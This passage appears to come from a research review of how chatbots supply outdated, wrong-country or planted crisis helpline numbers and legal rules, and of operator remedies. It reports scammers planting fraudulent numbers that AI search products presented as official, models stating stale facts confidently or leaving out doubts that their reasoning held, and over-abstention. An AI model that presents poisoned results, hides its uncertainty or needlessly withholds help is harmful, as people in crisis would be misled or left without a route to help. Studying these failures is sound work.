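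Search engines also return many old pages. In *HoH*, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) compared monthly copies of Wikipedia and turned the changes into 96,124 questions, each with a current and an outdated answer. They built a small search engine that held both old and new versions of the articles. Its top five results included a page with the current answer for 87% of questions and a page with the outdated answer for 88%.

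Giving newer pages more weight reduced the outdated figure to 50%, but the current figure also fell, to 70%. The trade-off could be worse for helplines, because a page's date shows when someone last changed the text, which may not be when anyone last checked the number. A charity that has kept the same number for ten years has little reason to update its contact page, while an article published yesterday can repeat a number that stopped working long ago.

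### Choosing between pages that disagree

Ouyang and colleagues also measured the harm a single outdated passage can do. They gave three open models a passage with the current answer and two related but unhelpful passages, then replaced one of the unhelpful passages with an outdated one. They provided the current date and the date of each passage, and instructed the models to prefer the latest information.

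| Model | Right, no outdated passage | Wrong, no outdated passage | Right, one outdated passage | Wrong, one outdated passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.0% | 4.3% | 81.1% | 14.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89.4% | 4.9% | 66.9% | 18.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 77.2% | 4.1% | 54.5% | 19.9% |

In the remaining cases the models expressed uncertainty. They often gave a confident wrong answer when a search found only outdated passages, but were more likely to admit they didn't know when it found neither outdated nor current ones. A person looking for help can therefore be worse off if the search finds an old directory page than if it finds nothing.

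Accuracy also depended on the order of the passages, and the best order differed between models. Given only the current and the outdated passage, the largest Llama model answered 90% of questions correctly when the newer one came first and 75% when it came last. Qwen did better when the newer one came last, answering 70% correctly compared with 42% when it came first.

Those models date from 2024, and newer ones handle outdated pages better. In a controlled test by Hu and colleagues, GPT-5.4 mini answered 70.8% of questions correctly when it had only the right pages, and 64.6% when it also had outdated ones. Accuracy fell to 55.6% when the researchers also added pages that answered a slightly different question, such as one about the United States instead of the whole world. They favoured pages newer than the right one, so the model could no longer rely on picking the latest. The test had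 only 144 questions, so the size of this second drop is uncertain (95% confidence interval about 1 to 17 points).

A model that has learned to favor recent pages may therefore still give a helpline number for the wrong country. It could use a newly updated page about an American eating disorder helpline instead of an older Irish page that is still correct. Hu and colleagues also found that a page's date and web address strongly affect whether models rely on it. When they swapped the addresses of correct and false pages without changing the text, accuracy fell by 23.6 points.

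Having a model judge each page separately before it answers can help. In a test that included deliberately false pages, this raised GPT-5.4 mini's accuracy from 43.1% to 57.6%, but it slightly lowered accuracy when the other pages were only outdated or irrelevant. Even when given a single correct page, a model may answer from memory instead. The same risk applies to facts the operator supplies.

### Copying the number exactly

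Once a model has chosen a page, it usually copies the number correctly. Seer Interactive checked customer service lines and found that when an AI product cited a page, the number in its answer appeared on that page 93% of the time. This suggests most of the wrong numbers in that check came from the choice of page. The agency sells services that help brands manage how they appear in AI answers, so it has an interest in finding a problem.

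The remaining 7% would be far too many for a crisis line, but software can catch most errors of this kind. A program can compare the digits in the answer with those on the cited page and block the reply if they differ, though this won't catch errors on the page itself.

### Outdated answers in live products

The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran the largest test of how deployed assistants answer current affairs questions. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put news questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. Journalists judged more than 3,000 answers, according to ASIS International. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, and major accuracy problems, including invented details and outdated information, in 20%.

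Some of the outdated answers were about prominent facts. The German broadcaster DW reports that an assistant still gave Olaf Scholz as chancellor a month after Friedrich Merz had taken office. ChatGPT identified Francis as the current pope several months after his death, according to The News International, and Gemini wrongly described changes to a law on disposable vapes. Assistants that miss front-page news from around the world can easily miss a change to a helpline that only the helpline's own website announced.

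The 20% figure includes other serious errors as well as outdated answers, so it doesn't measure how often answers were outdated. The examples also don't show whether the assistant failed to search, found an old page or misread a new one.

The study followed up a BBC study from February 2025, in which 51% of answers to questions about BBC news had significant problems. In the later study, the BBC's share was 37%. According to the press release from EBU (2025), 76% of Gemini's answers had significant problems, more than double the rate of any other assistant, largely because of poor sourcing. All these figures are for products from 2025, and newer models have since replaced the ones they used.

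### Planted phone numbers

A search can also return a false number that someone put online on purpose. In December 2025, Aurascape reported that scammers had got AI search products to present fraudulent airline numbers as official ones. The company sells security products for AI, so it benefits from concern about such attacks. iDrop News describes two of Aurascape's examples. Perplexity included a scam call centre's number when asked for the official Emirates reservations number, and a similar question about British Airways also produced a fraudulent number. Gizmodo reports that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, also showed planted numbers.

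Other reports of the same problem came earlier. An August 2025 entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents covers fraudulent customer support numbers in AI Overviews. People who called them reported unauthorised charges and other financial losses. Tech Edition describes the case of Alex Rivlin, who had used AI Overviews to look for the cruise line Royal Caribbean's phone number. Seer Interactive began its own check after a Reddit user posted a scam number that ChatGPT had given for Chase Bank.

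The targets named in these reports are travel companies and a bank, not crisis lines. Crisis lines may attract fewer scammers because their callers don't expect to pay, and a well-known number such as 988 appears on so many genuine pages that a false one would stand out. However, security companies mostly look for fraud against businesses and might not notice a planted helpline number.

Scammers target people who urgently need help. Graphika, which studies online manipulation, found false support numbers in search results for Apple Pay, Venmo and Cash App, placed where people trying to report fraud would find them. Someone who has just lost money is more likely to give account details to a stranger who offers to recover it. A small helpline with few web pages of its own could be vulnerable in the same way.

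### Searching a checked database instead

An operator can have the model search a directory that people maintain, such as ThroughLine's, instead of the open web. Each entry can record the country, the opening hours and the date of the last check. The software then selects entries by country code, so the result doesn't depend on how the model words a query. The directory should contain only one current entry for each service, so the model doesn't have to choose between conflicting pages. To get a fake number listed, a scammer would have to fool the person who checks the entries.

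A rough calculation shows how much this can help. If *p*₁ to *p*₅ are the chances that each step of a web search succeeds, given that the earlier ones did, the chance of a correct lookup is

*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄ × *p*₅.

If each of the five steps succeeds 95% of the time, *P* is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. With a directory, and software that pastes the number into the reply, the system only has to decide to look the number up and identify the right country. If each of those steps succeeds 95% of the time, both succeed about 90% of the time. The 0.2% of entries that would be out of date under monthly checks, in the earlier example, hardly change this. Nearly all the remaining errors come from not consulting the directory or from using the wrong country, so an operator with a good directory gains more from fixing those than from checking entries more often.

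The 95% figure is an assumption, and a model that skips the lookup may still remember the right number. A directory also covers only the services someone has added, so a web search may be the only way to find the number for a county's own support line.

### Real laws from the wrong place or year

Rules are harder to look up than phone numbers, even in a well-kept database. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) tested three legal research products that search collections maintained by LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the two dominant US legal publishers. LexisNexis had advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". The researchers registered 202 questions in advance and graded the answers by hand. Seventy of the questions depended on place or date, such as those about overturned cases or disagreements between courts.

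An answer counted as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support it. Refusals and answers without citations counted as incomplete.

| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | about 20% | about 62% | 17% |

All three hallucinated less often than GPT-4 without retrieval. Their error rates were slightly higher on questions that depended on place or time, but they also made many errors on general questions.

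Some wrong answers cited real cases. Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law against sleeping or camping on state-owned land as if it were in force, citing the case in which Missouri's Supreme Court had struck it down. In a preliminary test, the same product applied a standard for abortion cases that the US Supreme Court had abandoned in 2022. It linked to a real decision that described the old standard and that courts had not overturned, so a user who checked only that the link worked would have missed the error.

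An answer can fail in the same way when it relies on law from another jurisdiction. One question was whether disability law in the Sixth Circuit requires employers to help an employee whose disability makes commuting difficult. The Sixth Circuit is a federal appeals court whose rulings bind courts in four states. A ruling from another circuit might address the question clearly, but it would not settle it there. One answer relied on such a ruling, and Magesh and colleagues counted it as a hallucination even though the citation was real.

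These errors are hard to prevent because most retrieval systems rank documents by how closely their text resembles the question. A repealed law can resemble the question as closely as the law that replaced it, and two states can use nearly the same words for different duties. A teacher in Ohio who asks about reporting suspected child abuse could get an accurate summary of the Texas statute.

Removing outdated citations can still leave outdated claims in the answer. Westlaw's product sometimes repeated points from overruled cases without citing those cases. The researchers suspect that it hid citations to cases marked with a warning flag but kept the claims based on them, which made the least reliable claims the hardest to check.

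The products have changed since the researchers tested them between March and May 2024. LexisNexis released a second version soon afterwards. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises reading the results with caution for that reason. The error rates may well be lower now, but a search system can still fail to distinguish a current law from a repealed one.

### New York City's MyCity chatbot

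New York City launched a chatbot in 2023 to answer business owners' questions about local rules. Its answers included links so that users could check them. An investigation by two news sites, The Markup and THE CITY, found that the chatbot gave advice that would be illegal to follow. According to VICE, it advised landlords on how to discriminate against tenants who pay with federal housing vouchers, and told business owners that they could take a share of their workers' tips.

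The voucher advice may have come from a rule that holds elsewhere. Landlords in many parts of the United States can lawfully refuse housing vouchers, but New York City forbids it. A model that had learned the more common rule, or found a page about it, could have given a New York landlord this answer. The published examples don't show which step failed.

The city kept the chatbot online and strengthened its warnings. THE CITY (2024) reported in April that the chatbot was still encouraging illegal behaviour, although the city now labelled it "a beta product" on its page and told users to check its answers against the links. This left the checking to the people least able to do it, because a business owner who already knew the rule would have had no reason to ask. The New York City Comptroller (2026) later concluded in an audit that the chatbot appeared unable to give accurate or consistent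 information.

Zohran Mamdani, who became mayor on 1 January 2026, decided to end the chatbot as part of an effort to save money. On 30 January The Markup (2026) reported that his administration had not yet set a date for taking it down. VICE describes it as discontinued.

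## Evidence on facts supplied by the operator

An operator can give the model the right fact, either in the system prompt or next to the user's message, rather than rely on the model to find it. A counselling app for Irish students could supply today's date, the user's country, a notice that a campus line has closed, and a short list of current helplines. The model still writes the reply, so it may leave the helpline out, choose the wrong one or miscopy the number.

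A fixed message or banner, like the one Rufus began to show, avoids that last risk because the model doesn't write it. But it can contradict the model's reply beside it, as happened with Ash in Hart's test.

### Whether the model uses the supplied fact

A model may have learned about NEDA's now-closed helpline in training, while the operator's list gives the successor. Researchers study such knowledge conflicts by asking a model a question first without a document, then with one that gives a different answer.

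*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested which answer six models gave when a supplied document contradicted their memory. It used 1,294 questions on subjects such as drug doses, sports records and place names. Newer models have since replaced all six. When the document was right and GPT-4o's memory was wrong, GPT-4o gave the document's answer 90% of the time and kept its own 4% of the time. When the document was wrong and the model's memory was right, GPT-4o still gave the document's answer 61% of the time, and Claude Opus did so 31% of the time.

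The models followed the document less often when they assigned a higher probability to their original answer. For every 10-point rise in that probability, the share of replies that followed the document fell by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the subject. The models were also less likely to follow a document whose answer was far from their own. GPT-4o originally answered that a US congressman had become a committee chairman in 1975. It followed a document that gave the date as 1965, but not versions that gave 1899 or 2053.

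A helpline number with one wrong digit looks as plausible as the correct one, so operators can't expect a model to notice a typing error in the numbers they supply.

Newer models follow supplied text even more readily, but how often they do so depends on the structure of the conversation. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave five models false statements about 450 facts, mostly about films, books and other creative works. In one condition, the statement came just before the question. In another, the model had already answered the question in an earlier turn. In a smaller test with 100 of the facts, the models were told to use only their own knowledge. The table shows how often each model gave the false answer.

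| Model | Statement before the question | After the model had answered | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 85% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 84% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98% | 96% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96% | 53% | 71% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85% | 73% | 51% |

When told to answer only from the document, all five models did so every time. An operator can use this by stating that its helpline list overrides anything the model learned in training.

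The middle column matters for apps that add a helpline list only after they detect a crisis. If the chatbot has already recommended an old number, it may keep recommending it. The effect was strongest for well-known facts. Once Claude had given its own answer, it switched for 95% of the most obscure facts but only 72% of the most famous. Models may therefore be less likely to accept a correction to a national line that appears all over the web than a correction to a county helpline. The statements tested were false, though, and models might accept a true correction more easily.

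Instructions to rely on the text don't always work this well. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, told models to ignore their own beliefs and answer from a passage. GPT-5.2's accuracy was about 31 points lower when the passage made an implausible claim that contradicted the model's beliefs than when the passage agreed with them. Contradictions made little difference when the models only had to copy a sentence from the passage. Giving a helpline number from a list is closer to copying, and a new number is not an implausible claim.

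The wording around a fact can also affect whether a model uses it. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, gave 31 open models false statements such as "The capital of Poland is London" and then asked for the capital. In one Qwen model with 14 billion weights, the share of answers from memory changed by 95 percentage points when an unfinished sentence beginning "Of course" replaced the question. Every model was more likely to follow the false statement when a fluent, more detailed passage replaced it, typically by about 19 points. It may therefore help for an operator to explain that NEDA closed its helpline and that another charity now answers the number, rather than list the number alone. The largest model tested had 32 billion weights and some had no chat training, so the results may not apply to an operator's model, and the operator should test its own wording on it.

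### When the supplied fact is wrong

Measures that make a model less likely to ignore a correct update tend to make it more likely to follow a wrong one.

*Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) presents 317 cases in which official advice or rules had changed, in medicine, law, software and online platform policies. The researchers gave models outdated documents on questions the models had answered correctly without help. In one medical test, a Llama model switched to a wrong answer 30% of the time and a Qwen model 37% of the time. When the researchers told the models to follow the document, the rates rose to 66% and 75%. GPT-5.5 abandoned 74 of 83 correct medical answers after reading one outdated document. Open models given an up-to-date document followed it 97 to 100% of the time, so they had no general difficulty using supplied text.

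An operator could easily cause this error with 988. A system prompt written in August 2025 might correctly have stated that the line no longer had an LGBTQ+ option. If that sentence is still in the prompt, it could now override a newer model's correct information that the option has returned.

Whether an operator should worry more about the model ignoring its list or following outdated entries depends on the list's age. In the earlier example of 1,600 helplines, about 116 of the numbers in the model's memory were out of date after 18 months. If the model ignored corrections at GPT-4o's 4% rate, it would give about five wrong numbers. A list checked every month would contain about three outdated entries on average, and the model's memory could rarely fix those because the numbers changed after its training ended. Telling the model to follow this list therefore removes about five errors and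 adds almost none. Following a list last checked before the model's knowledge cutoff can add more errors than it removes, because the model may have learned newer numbers.

Ahmed and colleagues also tested what helps models detect that a document has expired. They took 50 changes with a clear end date for the old advice and gave models the same old document with a question dated before the change and again with one dated after it. The dates alone made little difference. When they added a statement of when the advice had stopped applying, a Qwen model with 72 billion weights switched to the new answer in all 50 cases, and a Llama model with 70 billion did so in 47. Smaller models improved less. An entry that includes "this line closed on 1 June" should therefore work better than one with only the date it was written.

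### Telling the model today's date

Telling a model the date can help it choose between an old fact and a new one when it has learned both, but can't help with a number that changed after training. Hossain and colleagues found that adding a date to the question often led small models to name the newer office-holder, but many operators put the date in the system prompt instead.

On 1 July 2025 Vietnam cut its provinces from 63 to 34 and abolished its districts, which changed almost every postal address. *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) tested 67 models on which province various old addresses belonged to, with and without mentioning the reform. At least 20 models had learned about the reform, in the sense that they usually gave the new province when the question mentioned it. But when the question mentioned neither the reform nor a date, 14 of those 20 gave only the new province in at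 most 11% of their answers.

Models often gave only an address's old province even when the system prompt included today's date. In a follow-up test with 80 addresses, 10 of 12 models answering without reasoning did so 68 to 100% of the time. The date worked better at the start of the question, in a phrase such as "As of December 2026". With GPT-6, moving the date there reduced the share of answers that gave only the old province by 74 percentage points. When models reasoned first, seven of eight never gave only the old province. Offering a tool that returned the date helped little on its own, because five of six models never called it when answering without reasoning.

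Operators can have their software add the date to each message before it reaches the model, but they should also check the model's answers about facts that haven't changed. With the date added, Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3 became 18 to 21 points less accurate about places whose province had kept its name, because they placed some of them in neighbouring provinces. Some models also come with a template that adds a date automatically, as the open model Muse-Glimmer does. Muse-Glimmer gave only the new province for 55% of old addresses with its template, compared with 9% without it. Two operators running the same model could therefore get very different answers, depending on whether they use the template.

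### Long prompts and long conversations

A commercial app's system prompt can include the helpline list among dozens of rules about tone, format and forbidden topics. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, gave five models between 10 and 160 simple rules at once, such as word limits and required words. By 80 rules, no model produced a reply that followed all of them.

The models may still have followed most of the rules. If a model followed each rule 95% of the time, and its mistakes were independent, it would follow all 80 only 0.95⁸⁰, or about 1.7%, of the time. But the operator can't know in advance which rule the model will miss. Moving the rules from the system prompt to the user's message had no consistent effect. With 160 rules, it helped some models and hurt others.

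The position of the helpline in the reply may matter too. *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026) found that three models' compliance with formatting instructions fell by 2 to 21% when they also had to do another task. Instructions about the end of a reply were the most vulnerable, and many apps give one when they ask the model to finish with a helpline. Making the formatting instruction more prominent and repeating it at the end of the prompt restored compliance to 90 to 100%, though the reminder became unreliable when there were several instructions.

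Models remember supplied facts better than they follow long lists of rules. Eliav also filled prompts with facts about an invented world and asked models about them. Recall stayed close to perfect up to roughly 64,000 to 128,000 tokens, then fell sharply. Near their limits, models mostly refused to answer, and they never made up an answer to any of 5,760 questions about facts that weren't there. A real helpline list may be riskier, because a model that misses the entry could give a number from its memory, whereas the models tested had no memories of the invented world.

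If each entry takes 40 tokens, a list of 1,600 helplines takes 64,000 tokens, the length at which Eliav's models began to have trouble. An operator that knows the user's country can supply just that country's entries, which also prevents the model from choosing another country's helpline.

Models can become worse at following an initial instruction as a conversation gets longer. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models in 1,400 simulated conversations of 50 turns each. Accuracy on a single instruction fell by 26% on average between the first turn and the last. It fell by 38% when three instructions were given at the start, and by 63% when instructions were added one at a time. The accuracy of the best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, fell by up to 12% with a single instruction and 40% when instructions accumulated.

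Shorter conversations may not have this problem. *ComplexIF* (2026) reports no effect of length between 4 and 10 user turns, but *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which models drifted from their instructions within eight rounds. One proposed explanation is that the system prompt receives less of the model's attention as the conversation grows. In *IHBench* (2026), 24 of 26 voice model configurations got worse at their tasks as conversations went on. Open-weight models declined fastest, and GPT Realtime 2 and GPT Realtime 1.5 did not decline.

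These tests measured formatting, style and set tasks, and none checked whether a model still gave the right helpline after 50 turns. But a person may talk to a chatbot for an hour before mentioning suicide. In Canaverde's test, accuracy returned to its starting level whenever a new instruction replaced the old one, which suggests that models follow recent instructions best. When a conversation turns to self-harm, an operator's software can therefore repeat the helpline entry beside the latest message.

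### Working out where the user is

A current list is no use if the app chooses the wrong country. The app can infer the country from the user's IP address, language, device settings or messages, but little research has measured how often each leads a chatbot to the right helpline.

An IP address usually identifies the country, because internet providers receive addresses in blocks that databases link to places, but it is less reliable for finding a town or county. It shows where the connection enters the internet, which isn't always where the person is. Hart's test showed that a VPN can change the helpline a chatbot gives. Roaming can have a similar effect, because mobile networks often send a traveller's data through the home country. A British tourist in Spain might appear to be in Britain on mobile data and in Spain on the hotel's wifi.

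A device's region setting usually stays the same when someone travels, while its time zone often updates by itself. A phone set to Britain but showing Spanish time probably belongs to a traveller. An app can use such a mismatch as a reason to ask where the user is, though a time zone alone can't distinguish between countries that share it.

A user's language is a weak clue to their country when several countries share it, as with English, Spanish, French, Arabic or German. Germany has about 84 million people, Austria about 9 million, and German-speaking Switzerland about 5.5 million. If people in all three places used a chatbot equally often, always assuming that German speakers are in Germany would be right about 85% of the time, but wrong for every Austrian and Swiss user. Austria's telephone counselling line is 142 and Switzerland's is 143, and Germany uses a different number from both.

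The user's own words are often the best evidence, but an app has to interpret them carefully. "I'm from Dublin" doesn't mean the person is in Dublin now. Someone in London may be asking on behalf of a sister in Toronto, so even an accurate phone location would give the wrong country. A traveller may need both the local emergency number for immediate danger and a crisis line at home with staff who speak their language. Short numbers such as 988 often don't work from abroad, so the app may need to give a full international number or a web chat for the home line.

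An operator can help by telling the model how it obtained the user's location. Given "Country: Spain, from IP address", the model can treat Spain as likely and revise that if the user mentions being somewhere else.

### What happens when the operator supplies nothing

Many developers build apps through an API without adding a date, location or helpline list. In October 2026 Cantor and colleagues published a comparison showing how differently the same models can behave in this setting. They tested GPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Scout on the 30 suicide questions from the earlier RAND study. They asked each model every question 100 times in its company's app and 100 times through an API with no system prompt, which gave 30,000 answers.

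Another model, GPT-4o mini, classified each answer as direct or not. A direct answer gave specific information or guidance on the question, while the rest refused, deflected or offered a general safety message. The classifications matched human judgements for 289 of 300 sampled answers.

| Questions | Direct answers in apps | Direct answers through APIs |
|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 62.2% | 77.4% |
| High risk | 48.4% | 80.1% |
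| Very high risk | 4.6% | 24.8% |
| Requests for advice or support | 72.4% | 91.2% |

The risk levels are the clinicians' ratings from the RAND study. The largest differences between the API and the app involved questions about how deadly a method is. Claude answered one such question, about firearms, in all 100 API runs and in none of the 100 app runs. Grok answered it 100 times through the API and 16 times in the app. Gemini went against the overall pattern, giving slightly more direct answers in its app (76.7%) than through its API (71.0%).

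The study measured only whether models answered the question, and did not check whether the helpline numbers they gave were correct, so an outdated number would have counted the same as a current one. One direct answer that the researchers print gives 988 for the United States and Canada and 111 for the UK.

A direct answer can also be the better one. When a user reported suicidal thoughts and asked for advice, Grok gave direct advice in all 100 API runs but in none of the 100 app runs. Cantor and colleagues note that giving crisis resources in reply is clinically appropriate, and that a refusal can do harm if it leaves the person without them.

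The study's closest measure of referrals is the share of direct answers to high-risk and very-high-risk questions that mentioned a crisis resource or a mental health professional. This share was 73.9% in the apps and 64.4% through the APIs, so more than a third of these API answers mentioned neither.

A small developer can't assume that its product will behave like the ChatGPT or Claude app, even if it uses the same model. The researchers give the example of a child who tells an AI character about suicidal thoughts in a video game whose developer never planned for a crisis. They expect results for products with their own system prompts to fall between those for the API and those for the companies' apps. They also question whether developers without clinical expertise or a large company's resources can build adequate safeguards. The test used single English messages, so it doesn't show what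 happens in longer conversations or other languages.

Location is a particular problem for these developers. API requests usually come from the developer's server, so the AI company sees that server's address instead of the user's. If a game studio with a server in Virginia had players in Ireland, nothing in the model's input would show this unless the studio included the country or a player mentioned it. The studio would need to send the country and a few current helplines with each request, and keep checking the numbers after release.

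## Evidence on deferring to another source

If a game studio gives its model neither a location nor a helpline list, the model can still avoid showing wrong numbers by not giving any from memory. Deferring to another source protects people from numbers that are outdated, invented or for the wrong place, but it leaves them to find the right one. Whether deferring is better depends on how often the model would be wrong, whether it can recognise those cases, and what people do when a chatbot sends them elsewhere.

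### Four ways to defer

The mildest form of deferring is to give a number and say that it may be out of date. The person has something to try, but must decide whether to trust it and look for another if it fails. If the same warning appears in every reply, it can't help anyone tell a reliable number such as 988 from a county line that closed last year.

A chatbot can instead ask which country the user is in. The user can answer in one word, but gets no help until they reply. Asking also only prevents the chatbot from giving information for the wrong country. If the user says they are in Ireland, it can still give an Irish number that has changed.

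A model can also defer by linking to a maintained directory. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) describes a reply from Claude Opus 5 that gave crisis numbers for the United States and Britain and a website for finding help elsewhere. Someone in another country would have to open the site, find their country and choose among the services listed. The directory must also be current, unlike the Steinberg Institute's page on NEDA's helpline.

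The most general way to defer is to give an instruction such as "call your local emergency number". It never goes out of date and is correct everywhere, but the person has to know the number, and many travellers don't. It also suits only immediate danger. People who ring a warm line because they don't want to take emergency help away from someone else may ignore an instruction to call 911. For a question about a rule, the equivalent is to name the kind of authority that can answer, such as the local child protection agency.

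### When to answer and when to defer

A short calculation shows how sure a chatbot should be before it gives a number. Let *B* be the value of a right number, *H* the harm of a wrong one and *D* the value of deferring, all compared with giving the person nothing. If the number is right with probability *p*, answering is worth on average

*pB* − (1 − *p*)*H*.

This is more than *D* only if

*p* > (*D* + *H*)/(*B* + *H*).

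Suppose *B* = 1, *D* = 0.6 and *H* = 2, so that a general route to help is worth 60% as much as the right number, and a wrong number does twice as much harm as the right one does good. The threshold is 2.6/3, or about 0.87. These values are illustrative, and none of the studies described here measured them.

The answer is right only if the chatbot has the right country, the number is still current and the model recalls the digits correctly. Suppose the chances are 0.90, 0.93 and 0.98, respectively. The 0.93 matches the earlier example, in which about 7% of helplines were stale after 18 months, and the other two are assumptions. If the three are independent, the chance that all of them hold is 0.90 × 0.93 × 0.98 = 0.82, which is below the threshold, so the chatbot should defer. If asking for the country raises the first chance to 0.99, the product becomes 0.90, and the chatbot should answer.

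Treating the three kinds of error as independent is also an assumption, and probably a false one. A chatbot may guess the wrong country more often for users from small countries, and also remember their helplines less well. The number would be right 81% of the time if the errors never coincided, and 90% if they overlapped as much as possible. The threshold lies between the two, so the overlap could change the decision to defer. It would not change the decision to answer after asking, because the number would then be right at least 90% of the time however the errors overlapped.

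Asking is less useful if some people never reply. An answer given after asking is worth about 0.71 on average, compared with 0.6 for deferring immediately. If people who leave get nothing, asking is better only when at least 85% reply. A chatbot can avoid this risk by giving the general route and asking for the country in the same message, so that people who leave still have a way to get help.

The threshold moves a good deal with the values. The table keeps *B* at 1.

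| Situation | *H* | *D* | Chance of being right needed to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong number only wastes a call | 0 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| The example above | 2 | 0.6 | 0.87 |
| A wrong number reaches someone who exploits the caller | 5 | 0.6 | 0.93 |
| Few people follow the general route | 2 | 0.2 | 0.73 |
| Deferral opens a current list for the right country | 2 | 0.9 | 0.97 |

This pattern doesn't hold for some outdated numbers. For example, the old ten-digit Lifeline number still connects, so giving it is nearly as useful as giving 988 and better than deferring, even if the model's information is certain to be out of date.

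### Whether models recognise stale knowledge

A model can apply such a rule only if it has a fair idea of *p*. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of whether models hold back when they should. It tested 20 models on questions from 20 datasets, including more than 35,000 that a model shouldn't answer outright. Some lacked necessary information or rested on a false premise, and others had answers that training data could no longer supply.

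To test outdated answers, the researchers took questions from FreshQA, the question set Vu and colleagues wrote for *FreshLLMs*. They counted a question as unanswerable if its answer had changed since the latest knowledge cutoff of any model tested. A model could pass by saying it didn't know, expressing uncertainty or adding a caveat. Another AI model judged the replies, and its judgments matched human labels on 88% of a sample.

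On these questions, the models that were more accurate overall were less likely to abstain when they should have. Across all the datasets, Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters abstained about equally well. An operator that switches to a more capable model therefore can't assume it will be better at recognising an old helpline number.

Kirichenko and colleagues also compared two models trained to reason step by step with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning versions abstained 24% less on average, even though the training had improved their accuracy. Their written reasoning often contained doubts that the final answer left out. A user who sees only the final answer could therefore get a helpline number stated with confidence, even when the reasoning included the possibility that the number had changed. The researchers suspect that the training rewards definite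 answers. A system prompt describing when not to answer made both kinds of model abstain more, with little increase in needless abstention, so operators have an easy partial remedy.

Those models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer results on reasoning are mixed. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested models on 6,069 pairs of images and robot instructions, and found that GPT-5.4 abstained less when it reasoned more. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports the improvement its title describes, so reasoning training doesn't have to reduce abstention. Both results are weak evidence about how models handle facts that have changed, because they come from robot instructions and incomplete questions.

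*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) used 8,220 prompts from AbstentionBench. It lists thirteen groups of questions that lack necessary information but only one group of stale questions. A model could therefore improve its average a great deal, and even score well, while being poor at noticing that a fact has changed.

Some 2026 models often decline to answer, but not because they have recognised which questions they can't answer. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) gave eight models multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, once with the correct answer among the options and once with a wrong option in its place. When the correct answer was present, ChatGPT Astra abstained 63% of the time, the Claude models 36 to 49%, the Gemini models about 6% and two ChatGPT 5.6 models almost never. Removing the correct answer raised abstention by only 5 percentage points on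 average, and the increase was statistically clear for just two models, ChatGPT Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, at about 11 points each. If models treat helpline questions the same way, one product would defer to another source instead of giving 988, the US crisis line, and another would confidently give a county number that no longer works.

Precise numbers seem to be especially hard for models to judge. In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested models on 2,226 dated US financial facts, such as a month's inflation rate or a company's closing share price. In one task the model only had to pick the right value from a few options. In another it also had to say whether it knew the value or was guessing. The researchers set aside facts that a model could get right by repeating the previous month's figure, which left chance accuracy at about 27%.

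GPT-5 picked the right value for 76% of the remaining facts but claimed to know only 38% of the full set. It was right on 95% of the facts it claimed to know and on 61% of those it said it didn't know. The gap was wider for share prices, where it got 59% right but claimed to know only 5%. A model like this would often withhold a number it could have given correctly. But picking a value from four options is much easier than producing ten digits, so the test probably makes GPT-5 look more overcautious than it would be with phone numbers.

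Llama 3.3 made the more dangerous mistake. Its accuracy fell to chance after mid-2021, but it kept reporting knowledge for another seven quarters, until early 2023. When Qian and colleagues told models to answer as if it were an earlier date, GPT-5's reports of prior knowledge fell from 39% to 1%, while its accuracy barely changed. An instruction can therefore change how often a model reports ignorance without changing its accuracy, so an operator that prompts a model to report ignorance should check whether it does so for the facts it gets wrong.

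A better signal may exist inside the model. Elbadry and colleagues, whose classifiers could tell outdated names from invented ones, also trained classifiers to predict from a model's internal activity whether a fact had changed since training. These scored 0.83 to 0.95 across six small models. When two models were asked the same question about a fact that had changed between their cutoffs, the signal was nearly always stronger in the older model. The researchers report that searching only when this signal appears gives similar accuracy with fewer searches. They tested facts about heads of government, coaches, chairs and owners, all of which change often. Developers who use a model through an API normally can't read its internal activity, so for now mainly AI companies and users of open models can use this method.

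### Recognising a crisis but giving an incomplete referral

Deferring to another source helps only if the reply includes a usable route to help. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 718 English conversations about suicide and self-harm. Licensed clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the users' messages. The user wrote once in 299 conversations and three times in nearly all of the other 419. The 25 models were given only a standard instruction to be a helpful assistant, and each went through the full set three times.

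Each conversation had its own list of criteria, 6,901 in all, which clinicians had revised from an AI draft and weighted by importance. The criteria covered recognising the crisis, de-escalation, compassion and pointing to resources. Three AI judges decided by majority whether the model's final reply met each criterion. On a sample of 75 conversations, the judges agreed with clinicians slightly more than the clinicians agreed with one another.

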